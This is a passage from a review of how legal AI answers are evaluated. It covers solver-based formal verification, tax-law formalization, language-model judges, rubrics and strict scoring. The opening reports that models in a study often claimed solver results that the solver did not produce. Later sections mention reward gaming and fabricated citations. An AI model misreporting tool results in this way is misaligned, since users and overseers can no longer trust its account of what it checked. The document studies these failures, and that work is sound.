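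For the middle column, the prompt told the models to obtain their classification by running the solver, but in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, they reported "entailed" or "contradicted" when the solver's actual result was neutral. A model's account of what the solver found may be a guess, so anyone who wants the solver's guarantee has to run the solver.

### Deriving the result with a program

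In formal verification, a person or a language model translates the rule into logic or code, and a program derives the result from the facts. The theft statute, read as a complete definition, becomes

$$\text{theft}\leftrightarrow\text{taking}\land\text{another's property}\land\text{intent to keep}$$

When the first two conditions are true and the third is false, the program always returns "no theft", which reveals the error in the first bicycle answer. If the program checks each step, it can also catch the error in the second answer, because nothing in the formula connects locks to theft. It can't catch the error in the third answer, which would pass if someone had encoded the neighboring state's statute.

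Solvers can also test whether the facts of a case break the law. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) encodes financial statutes and the facts of a regulator's case, and treats a contradiction between them as proof of a violation. If a violation is expected but the solver finds no contradiction, the system rewrites the encoding until one appears. That may help in modeling a case with a known outcome, but a contradiction produced this way can't confirm the outcome.

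### Translating tax law into code

Tax law is a natural place to try formal verification because so much of it is arithmetic. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) studies section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already found that the section gives two different results on the same facts.

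In the example, a husband has owned and lived in a house since 1996. His wife moves in when they marry on 15 January 1999, and a year later he sells the house because her job has moved. The full exemption requires two years of residence, but people who move for work can get a reduced one. The statute says to reduce the individual limit or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", without saying which applies to a couple where only one spouse meets the test. On one reading, the couple can exempt up to $500,000. On the other, each spouse has a separate limit, and hers is halved because she lived there for 12 of the required 24 months:

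$$250{,}000+\tfrac{12}{24}\times 250{,}000=375{,}000$$

Yadamsuren and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the inconsistency, using three prompts that gave increasingly specific hints. It succeeded only with the last one, which quoted the ambiguous phrase. Adding a translation of the section into Prolog, a programming language for logic, didn't improve the results.

They scored the reasoning separately from the result, as the share of relevant rules that the model both identified and applied. With the Prolog rules, GPT-4o's one successful answer covered two of the three relevant rules. It left out the provision on separate limits, which is one side of the conflict, so it reached the right conclusion from incomplete premises.

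The researchers then had a Prolog program do the reasoning. GPT-5 compared an early version with Lawsky's own formal models and found four errors:

- The program encoded only one of the two readings, so it could never find a conflict.
- It reduced the exemption according to the period of residence alone, when the statute uses the shortest of three periods.
- It reduced the exemption even for people who met the full two-year test.
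- It let one spouse's history count for both.

The corrected program calculates both readings, reports where they differ, and gives the same result every time. But the inconsistency it found was already known, and the program was corrected with the help of an expert's models. A lawyer working with a new statute would have neither a known inconsistency nor an expert's models to work from. The tax authority has also since issued a regulation that adopts the $375,000 reading, so a program that contains only the statute would report a conflict that no longer affects taxpayers.

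Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, worked on a much larger scale with American tax forms. Language models turned each computed cell of a form into a small function and corrected the functions using sample returns. The researchers then tested the programs on 51 other returns, written by accountants. For tax year 2025, GPT-6 with web search got 66% of returns entirely right when it did the calculations itself, while the program it wrote got 100% right. The first draft of that program, before any correction, got 95% right, so most of the improvement came from running code instead of calculating in text. Programs produced by the same method got 85% of returns right with Claude Opus 5.5 and 72.5% with Claude Fable 5.1.

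The forms are easier to translate than statutes, because the tax authority has already turned the law into instructions for ordinary taxpayers. The test returns also ran only about 73% of the programs' branches, so errors could remain in the rest. To look for them, Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells and tried to prove that Opus's code matched the reference code for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. Opus had made errors in six of the other seven. In the last one, the reference code wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount instead of the $200,000 in the official instructions.

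### Formally verified law as a reward

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose a design for training legal models with formal verification. They state that they have not benchmarked it.

In one design, a language model translates legal rules into an extension of Catala, a programming language for statutes that *Catala* (2021) introduced. A small separate program, the kernel, then checks the translation for inputs that produce no result or conflicting results, and uses a solver to test conditions that must always hold, for instance that nobody owes negative tax. A translation earns the full reward if it is well formed and passes a set of worked examples, part of the reward if it is well formed but breaks a required condition, and nothing if it is malformed.

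Heydari and Leowald's simplest example is the German law on deadlines. Suppose a one-month period starts with an event on 31 January 2027. There is no 31 February, so the period ends on the last day of the month, 28 February. That is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 1 March. They would use the kernel to prove that the final deadline never falls before the event or before the date calculated without the weekend rule. But a program that omitted the weekend rule would also meet both conditions, because its final deadline would be the date calculated without that rule. Only a worked example in which the period ends on a weekend would reveal the mistake.

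They propose a weaker guarantee for questions that require judgment. When American courts decide whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce, they consider five factors, such as whether the activity is economic. The kernel would require the model to mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and to give a reason, but it would not test whether the reason is good. In the bicycle example, this check would force the model to address A's intent, but the model could still wrongly mark it as met.

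Heydari and Leowald argue that a model can't game this reward, because the kernel rewards only what it can certify. But they accept that a translation can encode the wrong rule and still pass. To reduce this risk, they would translate the code back into ordinary language and compare the result with the statute.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related reward outside law. A model receives facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It argues for each possibility and writes formal proofs for the first two, which the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects. Each line of argument earns its own reward, so a faulty proof lowers the model's total reward even when the final answer is right. Across six benchmarks, the system beat the best competing methods by an average of 1.83% to 6.39%, depending on the model. Some of this gain probably comes from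 letting the model repair rejected proofs before it answers. The problems also include every rule the model needs, whereas a client's question almost never does.

### Objections and replies

#### Terms without a fixed meaning

Many legal terms are open-textured, meaning that their wording doesn't settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. The term "serious defect" in the tenant's case is also open-textured. A program can require a serious defect before it allows a rent reduction, but someone still has to decide whether broken heating is one.

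Heydari and Leowald reply that precedents gradually settle such questions. If a court bans mopeds from the park because they are fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun, the same reasoning covers motorized scooters. An ambulance raises a new consideration, so a court could still decide either way.

The weak point of this method is that precedents can be overturned. In *Stewart v. Dutra*, which Heydari and Leowald mention, a court of appeals relied on an earlier ruling about a construction platform to hold that a dredge was not a vessel. The Supreme Court then held that it was. A program built on the earlier ruling would have derived the wrong result without any logical error.

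#### Rules with exceptions

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. Legal rules, however, are often defeasible, meaning that a further fact can trigger an exception and defeat the conclusion. For example, the theft rule applies if A takes the bicycle and means to keep it, but an exception might cover people who honestly believe that the owner has agreed.

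Catala can handle this because it uses a logic of general rules and exceptions. As Heydari and Leowald explain, if exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception's result. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided the rule's condition is met. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict for a lawyer to resolve.

Before encoding a law's exceptions, a programmer has to find them, and they may be far from the main rule. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized. The criteria changed in 2015, but a transitional provision, found in an addendum rather than in the definition, let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. When Bae added this provision to a program, its results matched the status companies had reported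 for themselves 89–90% of the time, up from 83–86%.

#### Errors in translation

If the code misstates the law, the program's results will be wrong even though they follow logically from the code. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this and propose checking the code against worked examples from legal commentaries and automatically generated tests, and printing it beside the statute so that lawyers can compare the two paragraph by paragraph.

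One can also compare several translations. Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to find every combination of conditions on which two models' versions of a provision disagree. Of the 304 pairs that had enough in common to compare, about half disagreed in at least one situation. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police, and legal commentators disagree about the same clause. In such a case, the comparison shows a lawyer which question to decide. It can't reveal an error that all the translations share.

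Shared errors are also a problem when one person both interprets the law and writes the correct answers for the test. Bae points out that a program can then score well by repeating that person's reading, and so uses the companies' own reports as a separate standard. Two readings of the transitional provision led to different results in 189 cases, and the reports supported Bae's reading in 130 of them. This is better evidence than agreement with Bae's own answers, but it only shows how companies applied the provision. A court could read it differently.

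## Are language-model judges and rubrics better at finding legal errors?

Formal verification takes a lot of work for every statute, so developers who want more than a similarity score usually use a language-model judge. A judge can mark a fabricated citation as a serious error even if the citation changes only one word in 200 and so barely lowers the ROUGE-1 score. Whether the judge does so depends on what it compares the answer with and how it goes through the answer.

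### What does the judge compare the answer with?

The table shows the main designs. Suppose an answer tells the tenant to reduce her rent under section 92, which doesn't exist.

| Design | The judge compares the answer with | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Generic criteria | Qualities such as accuracy and clarity, the same for every question | Only what the judge remembers of the tenancy act |
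| Reference answer | An expert's answer to the same question | The reference cites section 14 |
| Rubric written for the task | Points that an answer to this question must contain | The criterion "bases the reduction on section 14" |
| Separate claims | A source text, one claim at a time | Nothing in the act supports the claim about section 92 |

Many systems combine these. BenGER's judge, for example, uses general criteria but also receives the reference solution.

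A judge with only generic criteria has to rely on its own knowledge of the law. According to the research that Nagl reviews, judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. They are therefore least useful on hard questions, where answers most need checking. Wendlinger, Braun and colleagues (2024) had open models grade German students' criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or rubric. Nagl reports that correlations between the models' grades and research assistants' grades were near zero or negative.

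A reference answer helps a language-model judge. *LEXam* (2026), a benchmark built from 340 Swiss law exams, gives its judge the professor's answer. Nagl reports that this judge passed the "alternative annotator test". To pass, a model must match the other experts about as well as a left-out expert does. The three experts agreed with each other only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, so the standard was not very demanding.

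### LeMAJ: checking one claim at a time

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, asked four lawyers how they review an answer. They described checking it piece by piece against the source, so the researchers built a judge that does the same. It receives a contract, a question and an answer, but no reference answer. It splits the answer into "legal data points", which are statements that make sense alone, and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also adds any important statement that is missing. With $C$, $I$, $N$ and $M$ for the numbers of correct, incorrect, irrelevant and missing points,

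$$\text{correctness}=\frac{C}{C+I},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{C}{C+N},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{C}{C+M}$$

The relevance score is the F1 of precision and recall. In one example about payment terms, the answer contained two correct statements and an irrelevant one, and omitted that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. Its correctness is 2/2, or 1, and its relevance is 2/3.

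Enguehard and colleagues tested LeMAJ on a private collection of about 1,000 questions and answers on contracts, and on 170 from LegalBench. The model had made so few mistakes on LegalBench that they wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers themselves. These are the correlations with lawyers' grades for correctness:

| Measure | Private collection | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.09 | 0.16 |
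| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Generic judge of correctness | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Generic judge of hallucination | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| LeMAJ | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The generic judges did no better than counting words. They ran on the same model as LeMAJ (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and also received the contract, so LeMAJ's advantage probably comes from checking each claim separately.

The correlation of 0.26 is still low, and the correlation of 0.70 may depend heavily on the 20 planted answers. More than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct, so a few wrong ones can change the correlation a lot. This also makes LeMAJ's 95% accuracy on the private collection less impressive, because a judge that gave every answer full marks would have been right more than 90% of the time.

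LeMAJ also needs the right source. A contract usually contains the answers to questions about its own terms, but the tenant's question requires the tenancy act. If the judge received only her lease, it could not tell that section 92 doesn't exist.

Splitting the answers also helped human graders agree on correctness. Two legal experts gave the same correctness grade to 77% of 150 answers on a five-point scale. When they labeled the data points instead, their agreement rose to 88%. Some of this gain may come from the simpler labels, since people agree more easily on coarse categories. Agreement on relevance barely changed (53% and 54%).

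### DeCE: criteria drawn from the reference answer

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, split up the reference answer too. Their method, DeCE, starts from reference answers in which legal editors have separated the required information from material that is merely helpful. A language model turns the required part into criteria and checks how many of them the answer meets, which gives recall. It then breaks the answer into elements and checks how many the reference supports, which gives precision. The final score counts recall more heavily:

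$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

The collection has 224 questions on American state and federal law. Four experts, each with more than ten years' experience, assessed the precision and recall of 100 answers from five models to 20 of the questions.

| Measure | Correlation with the experts' $F_2$ |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 |
| BLEU | 0.12 |
| Judge that gives one grade from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker, which compares claims without ranking their importance | 0.38 |
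| G-Eval, a judge with general criteria | 0.42 |
| GPTScore, a judge with general criteria | 0.48 |
| DeCE | 0.78 |

All the judges in the table had access to the reference answer, so DeCE's lead isn't due to extra information. But the comparison favors DeCE in other ways. The experts graded by DeCE's own scheme, checking whether each answer satisfied the criteria. Yu and colleagues also emphasized recall partly because DeCE agreed with the experts better on recall (0.80) than on precision (0.69). Only one expert assessed each answer, so agreement between experts couldn't be measured.

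Experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the model had extracted. They revised 11.95%, discarded 0.7% and added another 2.0%. This matters because writing rubrics by hand is slow. Nagl cites a Chinese benchmark, PLawBench, on which each task took about three hours of expert time.

### How much does a rubric written for the task help?

Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the task does the most to bring a language-model judge's grades closer to human ones. *GradeLegal* (2026), one of the clearest comparisons, used German students' exam solutions. When GPT-5 had neither a sample solution nor a grading scheme, its weighted kappa with human graders was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With both, it rose to 0.60 and 0.91. The grading scheme alone helped more than the sample solution alone. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders, and the public-law figures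 come from only 16 scripts.

Nagl also describes *Grading Machines* (2026), a study of 205 student scripts from four American law-school exams. The correlation between GPT-5's grades and the professors' grades ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and from 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric.

Model judges also agree fairly well with legal experts on individual criteria. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts checked answers to 50 Chinese legal tasks against detailed rubrics. They agreed with the judge, a small open model, on 79% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), newer judges applied attorney-written criteria and agreed with the majority view of three attorneys at a kappa of about 0.71 to 0.73.

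#### JudgmentBench and the case for comparing answers in pairs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgmentBench* that rubrics can do badly even when lawyers apply them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice at three levels of quality. The instructions for each level differed in how deep, precise, complete and clear the answer should be. Then 51 practicing attorneys either scored answers with an expert-written rubric or picked the better of two answers.

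| Method | Rank correlation with the intended order | Single judgments that favor the better answer | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the better of two answers | 0.908 | 67% | 1.9 minutes |
| Scoring with the rubric | 0.150 | 54% | 4.7 minutes |

The gap looks much larger in the first column because that column pools many judgments. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 judgments per task. If each judgment is right 67% of the time and they are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

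The rubrics often failed to tell the answers apart. On a single criterion, two answers from different levels received the same score about three-quarters of the time.

Longer answers also had an advantage. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues ran 300 further comparisons in which the better answer was shorter. They estimate that about 66% of the attorneys' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. If the same share applies to the attorneys' overall rate of 67%, they would pick the better answer only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the rubric's 54%. But length and quality are hard to separate, because a careful legal analysis often needs more words.

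GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern when it did the grading. The rank correlation between its ordering of the quality levels and the attorneys' ordering was 0.375 when it compared pairs and 0.200 when it used the rubric. Seven other models also did better with pairs.

The experiment is strong evidence that lawyers can rank polished work more easily than score it. It is much weaker evidence about finding legal errors, because the levels differed in general quality and the researchers did not plant any invalid law. Comparing pairs can also miss an error that both answers share, since the grader must prefer one even if both rely on section 92.

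### Three failed judgments that scored 85 to 90 points

The most serious counterexample comes from Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for the Chamber take a knowledge test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass the written part, a candidate must score at least 50 out of 100 points and make no cardinal error, which is a mistake so basic that it fails the candidate regardless of score.

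In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The models could search statutes and earlier decisions, which human candidates could not. The researchers had one attempt, with the same time limits as the candidates, and did not edit the results. The official committee then graded the three judgments.

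Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same judgments, the grading criteria, and the correct legal analysis of the case. The table lists the committee's points first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
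| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

For GPT-4.1, the judge's total is 51 points higher than the committee's, and 50 of those points come from the criteria for provisions and facts. Their scores for language were nearly the same. The committee found cardinal errors in all three judgments and would have failed them regardless of points.

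A specialist would easily notice the errors. Claude's judgment cited nonexistent articles and misread Article 107(3) of the procurement law, a central provision. GPT-4.1's judgment relied on irrelevant case law and, in the committee's view, dealt with a legal problem that was not in the case. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided and repeated provisions from the exam paper without interpreting them, yet GPT-4o gave it 28 of 30 points for its use of the law.

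The committee members admitted that some of the texts had looked convincing to them too. One said that GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Karp and colleagues say that GPT-4o's comments focused on surface features.

This was a small test, with three judgments and one judge model that is now old. The eight official criteria behind the table would also fit almost any judgment. One, for instance, is whether the provisions are "existing, necessary and applicable". Only the correct analysis was specific to the case. A rubric that included the correct application of Article 107(3) as a criterion might have worked better. Still, GPT-4o gave nearly full marks to three wrong answers even though it had the right one, so supplying a reference doesn't guarantee that a judge model will use it.

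### Faults that judges share with similarity scores

#### A preference for length and polish

Nagl lists a preference for long answers as a known weakness of language-model judges, and the judge in the Romanian study may have had it too. GPT-4o's grades in the Polish exam suggest that fluent language can also mislead a judge.

#### A single path through the case

A judge given one reference answer can mark a different valid argument as an error. Nagl reports that BenGER's judge differed from human graders most on presentation and on results that a solution had reached by another path. DeCE's precision also counts correct law as unsupported if the reference answer doesn't mention it, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's median precision of about 0.42 doesn't mean that most of its statements were false.

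Adding more language-model judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In a Thai study that Nagl describes, three bar examiners disagreed on how to grade essays where the grading rules didn't cover the issue. Of 26 language-model judges, 22 gave grades that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

#### A limited penalty for a decisive error

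Even a judge that spots every error may take off too little for the one that matters. Suppose an answer makes nine correct statements, which cover everything in the reference answer, and then tells the tenant that she owes no rent for the rest of the lease. LeMAJ's correctness is 9/10. DeCE's precision is also 0.9 and its recall is 1, so

$$F_2=\frac{5\times 0.9\times 1}{4\times 0.9+1}\approx 0.98$$

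The tenant could lose her home by following this advice, but the error lowers the score by only two hundredths. The rubric for LexFlip's judge had a similar flaw, since it deducted one point out of ten for each legal error.

Under the Polish criteria, a judgment with no points for legal provisions could still score 70. The committee's rule on cardinal errors prevents such a judgment from passing. Nagl points out that nobody tested whether giving the language-model judge such a rule would have changed its grades.

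People can also manipulate a judge through the text it grades.

### Do stronger judges change the picture?

Studies from the second half of 2026 show that language-model judges agree closely with human reviewers on some tasks and weakly on others. In *LegalScope*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade 28 model versions on exam questions and on arguments about real Chinese court cases. The judge had reference answers for the exam questions, and its scores on them had a correlation of 0.91 with those of human reviewers. For the court cases, it scored three general qualities: whether the cited law was relevant, whether the answer kept to the task and the given facts, and whether the conclusion followed. Its correlation with two lawyers on these cases was only 0.31. The tasks differ in other ways, and disagreement between the lawyers may have lowered the figure, but the contrast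 fits Nagl's view that judges need something specific to compare answers with.

The court-case grades may also show self-preference, a tendency to favor answers in the judge's own style. As the judge, GPT-5.5 gave its own strongest setting the highest average, 92.8 out of 100. The lawyers gave that setting 77.9 and placed eight other versions above it, though their ranking is rough because they read only ten answers from each version. Both the judge and the lawyers gave lower average scores for the relevance of the cited law than for the validity of the argument.

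Scores also depended on the wording of the rubric. One lawyer gave 200 court-case answers an average score of 75.5. Automatic scoring of the same answers averaged 76.8 with an initial checklist, 56.3 with a stricter rubric and 71.3 with the final version. With a pass mark of 60, the average score would therefore be a fail under the stricter rubric and a pass under the other two.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared three strong language-model judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with three law students trained in human-rights law. The judges and students rated GPT-5.4's reasoning on 22 freedom-of-expression cases and could compare it with the court's own reasoning. On average, both groups ranked three ways of prompting GPT-5.4 in the same order. The judges agreed well with each other, but their ratings of individual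 responses agreed only weakly with the students' ratings. Raina and colleagues call the judges reliable but not valid, meaning that their grades are consistent but don't measure what the students' grades measured. As with similarity scores, the judges' average grades are more trustworthy than any single grade.

GPT-5.4 did better as a judge in the Colombian study, where it had a list of the ideas each answer should cover. Manrique and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.635 between its grades and the legal team's, and 83% of its grades were within one point of the team's on the five-point scale.

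In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) used three open models to grade solutions to 81 German public-law cases against reference solutions, and took the median score. To check this method, they also graded the reference solutions themselves, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong case, which scored 0. Like the identical and unrelated pairs that researchers used to check similarity scores, this test doesn't show whether a judge would notice one wrong provision in an otherwise correct solution.

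Using several judges can help. Zubaer and colleagues note that in *GradeLegal*, pooling models raised agreement with examiners by up to 0.15 kappa over a single model. The benefit shrinks when the judges make the same mistakes. Outside law, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median of three language-model judges repeated 82 of 84 grading errors that a different kind of model had made with high confidence.

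## How can an evaluation make one fatal legal error count?

A judge can find a fatal error and still take off too few points for it, and giving the criteria different weights doesn't prevent this. Suppose a rubric for the tenant's question has seven criteria. The central conclusion, that she may reduce her rent, has a weight of 3. Three criteria, such as citing section 14, have a weight of 2, and three minor ones have a weight of 1. The usual score is

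$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets every criterion except the central conclusion earns 9 of 12 points, or 75%, although it tells the tenant to keep paying the full rent. An answer that gets the conclusion right and leaves out only the three minor points also earns 75%.

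Averaging the results of other checks causes the same problem. If nine of an answer's ten citations are sound but the one its conclusion depends on is fabricated, the answer still scores 90%. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) likewise compares each sentence of a summary with its source and averages the results.

An evaluator can score an answer by its lowest result instead of its average, so that one failure decides the outcome. With a rubric, an answer then passes only if it meets every criterion.

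### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench*, from the testing company Vals AI, uses this all-or-nothing rule. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions on American law, spending about four hours on each. Every question has a reference answer and a list of yes-or-no criteria, nine on average. The attorneys considered each criterion necessary for a correct answer and the full list sufficient. Criteria are weighted from 1 to 3, and at least one with a weight of 3 covers the central legal conclusion.

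An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its sources pass verification. The whole answer fails if even one cited web address is invalid or doesn't lead to the claimed authority. The benchmark also reports partial credit, calculated with the formula above.

Thirteen models answered the questions with access to web search and a case-law database. These are six of the results:

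| Model | Fully correct | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% |

The best model here gave a fully correct answer to fewer than half of the questions, although partial credit of 85% could suggest that a model is right about 85% of the time. Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026, *Legal Research Bench* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 55.8% on its 208-question test set. Vals AI defends the strict rule by arguing that "a partially correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one", because it may seem sound.

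The failures were often serious. Averaged over the 13 models, the answers divide as follows (the third figure is calculated from the others):

| Outcome | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | 27.2% |
| Misses a central criterion | 29.5% |
| Misses only criteria with lower weights | 39.0% |
| Meets every criterion but fails the source check | 4.3% |

Three models failed one of the public questions in different ways. A Virginia company leased two refrigerated trailers through a finance company, the compressors broke down, and the manufacturer went bankrupt. The company wanted to know whether it could stop paying the finance company. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all of which checked out, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the points.

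GPT-5.4 grades the answers. To test it, three attorneys applied 341 criteria to 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with their majority view 87.4% of the time, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time. Nagl cautions that these two figures are not directly comparable, because a majority is a steadier standard than a single attorney. On whether a whole answer was correct, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 86.7% of the time.

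### The case against all-or-nothing scoring

#### One bad criterion can decide the result

In the same test, GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about one in ten of the criteria that the attorneys had passed. If these mistakes were independent, a flawless answer graded on nine criteria would pass only about 37% of the time. The 86.7% agreement on whole answers suggests that the mistakes cluster in fewer answers, but 45 answers are too few to measure this precisely.

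The criteria can be faulty too. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet. If each belonged to a different task, 14% of the tasks would have been impossible to pass. On the corrected set, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks.

Longer rubrics also give an answer more chances to fail. In *Legal Research Bench*, models passed 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Some of this gap may exist because the questions with more criteria are harder.

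#### Strict scores contain less information

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* reported that 13 of 28 models passed none of Harvey's tasks. A developer who improved one of these models might see no change in its score. Strict scores are also noisier. In *Legal Research Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8's standard error was 2.4 percentage points for fully correct answers and 1.1 for partial credit. Only two of the 12 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking differed by more than chance could easily explain.

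#### Valid answers can fail

If the tenant's lawyer makes a defensible argument that her broken heating is not a "serious defect", the 30-day repair period is irrelevant, but the answer will still fail under a strict rubric that requires it. Nagl proposes separate paths through the rubric for such cases, and a human examiner for arguments that nobody foresaw.

A language-model judge can fail an answer that agrees with the reference because the answer adds detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested such a judge on Korean questions about statutes and found a false-negative rate of 10.8%, where a false negative is an answer that people accepted but the judge failed. Most false negatives occurred when the official answer was short and the model's answer was more specific.

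*Legal Research Bench* limits the problem by including only questions whose answers attorneys can agree on. This excludes advice on strategy, negotiation and many drafting choices, where all-or-nothing scoring would be much harder to justify.

#### Failing only the fatal errors

A compromise is to list the fatal errors in advance, fail any answer that contains one, and give the rest partial credit. The Polish exam committee's rule on cardinal errors works this way. With the seven criteria for the tenant's question, the three methods give:

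| Answer | Partial credit | All or nothing | Fatal-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits one minor point | 92% | Fails | 92% |
| Omits all three minor points | 75% | Fails | 75% |
| Gets only the central conclusion wrong | 75% | Fails | Fails |

It is difficult to decide which errors should count as fatal. Nagl notes that examiners disagree about which errors should fail a script by themselves. The choice also greatly affects the results. If *Legal Research Bench* passed every answer that missed only lower-weighted criteria, the average pass rate could rise from 27% to as much as 66%. But many of those criteria require a particular statute or controlling case, so some of the newly passing answers would be unsafe to use.

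### How to test an evaluator before trusting it

Whatever the scoring rule, it depends on a check that can recognize a fatal error. A developer can test this with answers that lawyers have confirmed as correct, making two new versions of each:

- **A decisive edit.** One small change makes the answer legally wrong, for example "section 92" for "section 14", or "may not" for "may".
- **A harmless rewording.** The wording changes but the law, the reasoning and the advice stay the same.

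The developer then reports how often the check rejects each version. These invented results show why both rates matter:

| Check | Rejects edited answers | Rejects reworded answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Accepts only wording close to the reference | 5% | 60% | −55 points |
| Reads the law | 90% | 8% | 82 points |

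An evaluation needs both sets of answers, because a check that rejects everything would look best on the edited answers alone and one that accepts everything would look best on the reworded answers alone. We would expect a similarity score to produce results like those in the third row. The difference between the two rejection rates is a useful summary, but a check that rejects 100% of the edited answers and 18% of the reworded ones would also have a difference of 82 points, and it would waste more of a lawyer's time by rejecting more of the reworded answers.

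#### A paired test from medicine

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six open models as judges of AI agents that order drugs and laboratory tests in patients' records. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Another 60 copies had harmless changes, such as reordered fields.

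When these judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 89% of the most dangerous errors, but also 56% of the correct runs. Overall, they flagged faulty runs no more often than the correct originals. Many of the errors didn't change the final answer, so the judges couldn't see them. When the judges also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data from the patient's record, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct runs. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, they then flagged the faulty run about 80 percentage points more often than the correct one.

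A legal judge that sees an answer but not the statute is in a similar position.

#### Choosing the edits and the rewordings

LexFlip covers the first half of the paired test, since reversing the law moved embedding scores by only 2% to 4% of their range. Mujahid and colleagues provide evidence on the second half. They reworded summaries, including summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, in seven ways that should not affect accuracy. All six automatic accuracy measures they tested reacted to some extent. On the legal summaries, AlignScore fell sharply after paraphrasing, and several measures did poorly on negations that kept the meaning, as when "the tenant may reduce the rent" becomes "the tenant is not barred from reducing the rent". These measures compare a summary with its source, so even checks that don't use a reference answer can penalize harmless rewording.

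*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends a control paraphrase that changes about as many words as the edit it is compared with. Comparing the two shows whether a check reacts to the change in legal meaning or to any change in wording. A legal test also needs complete rewordings, because a real answer rarely follows the reference sentence by sentence.

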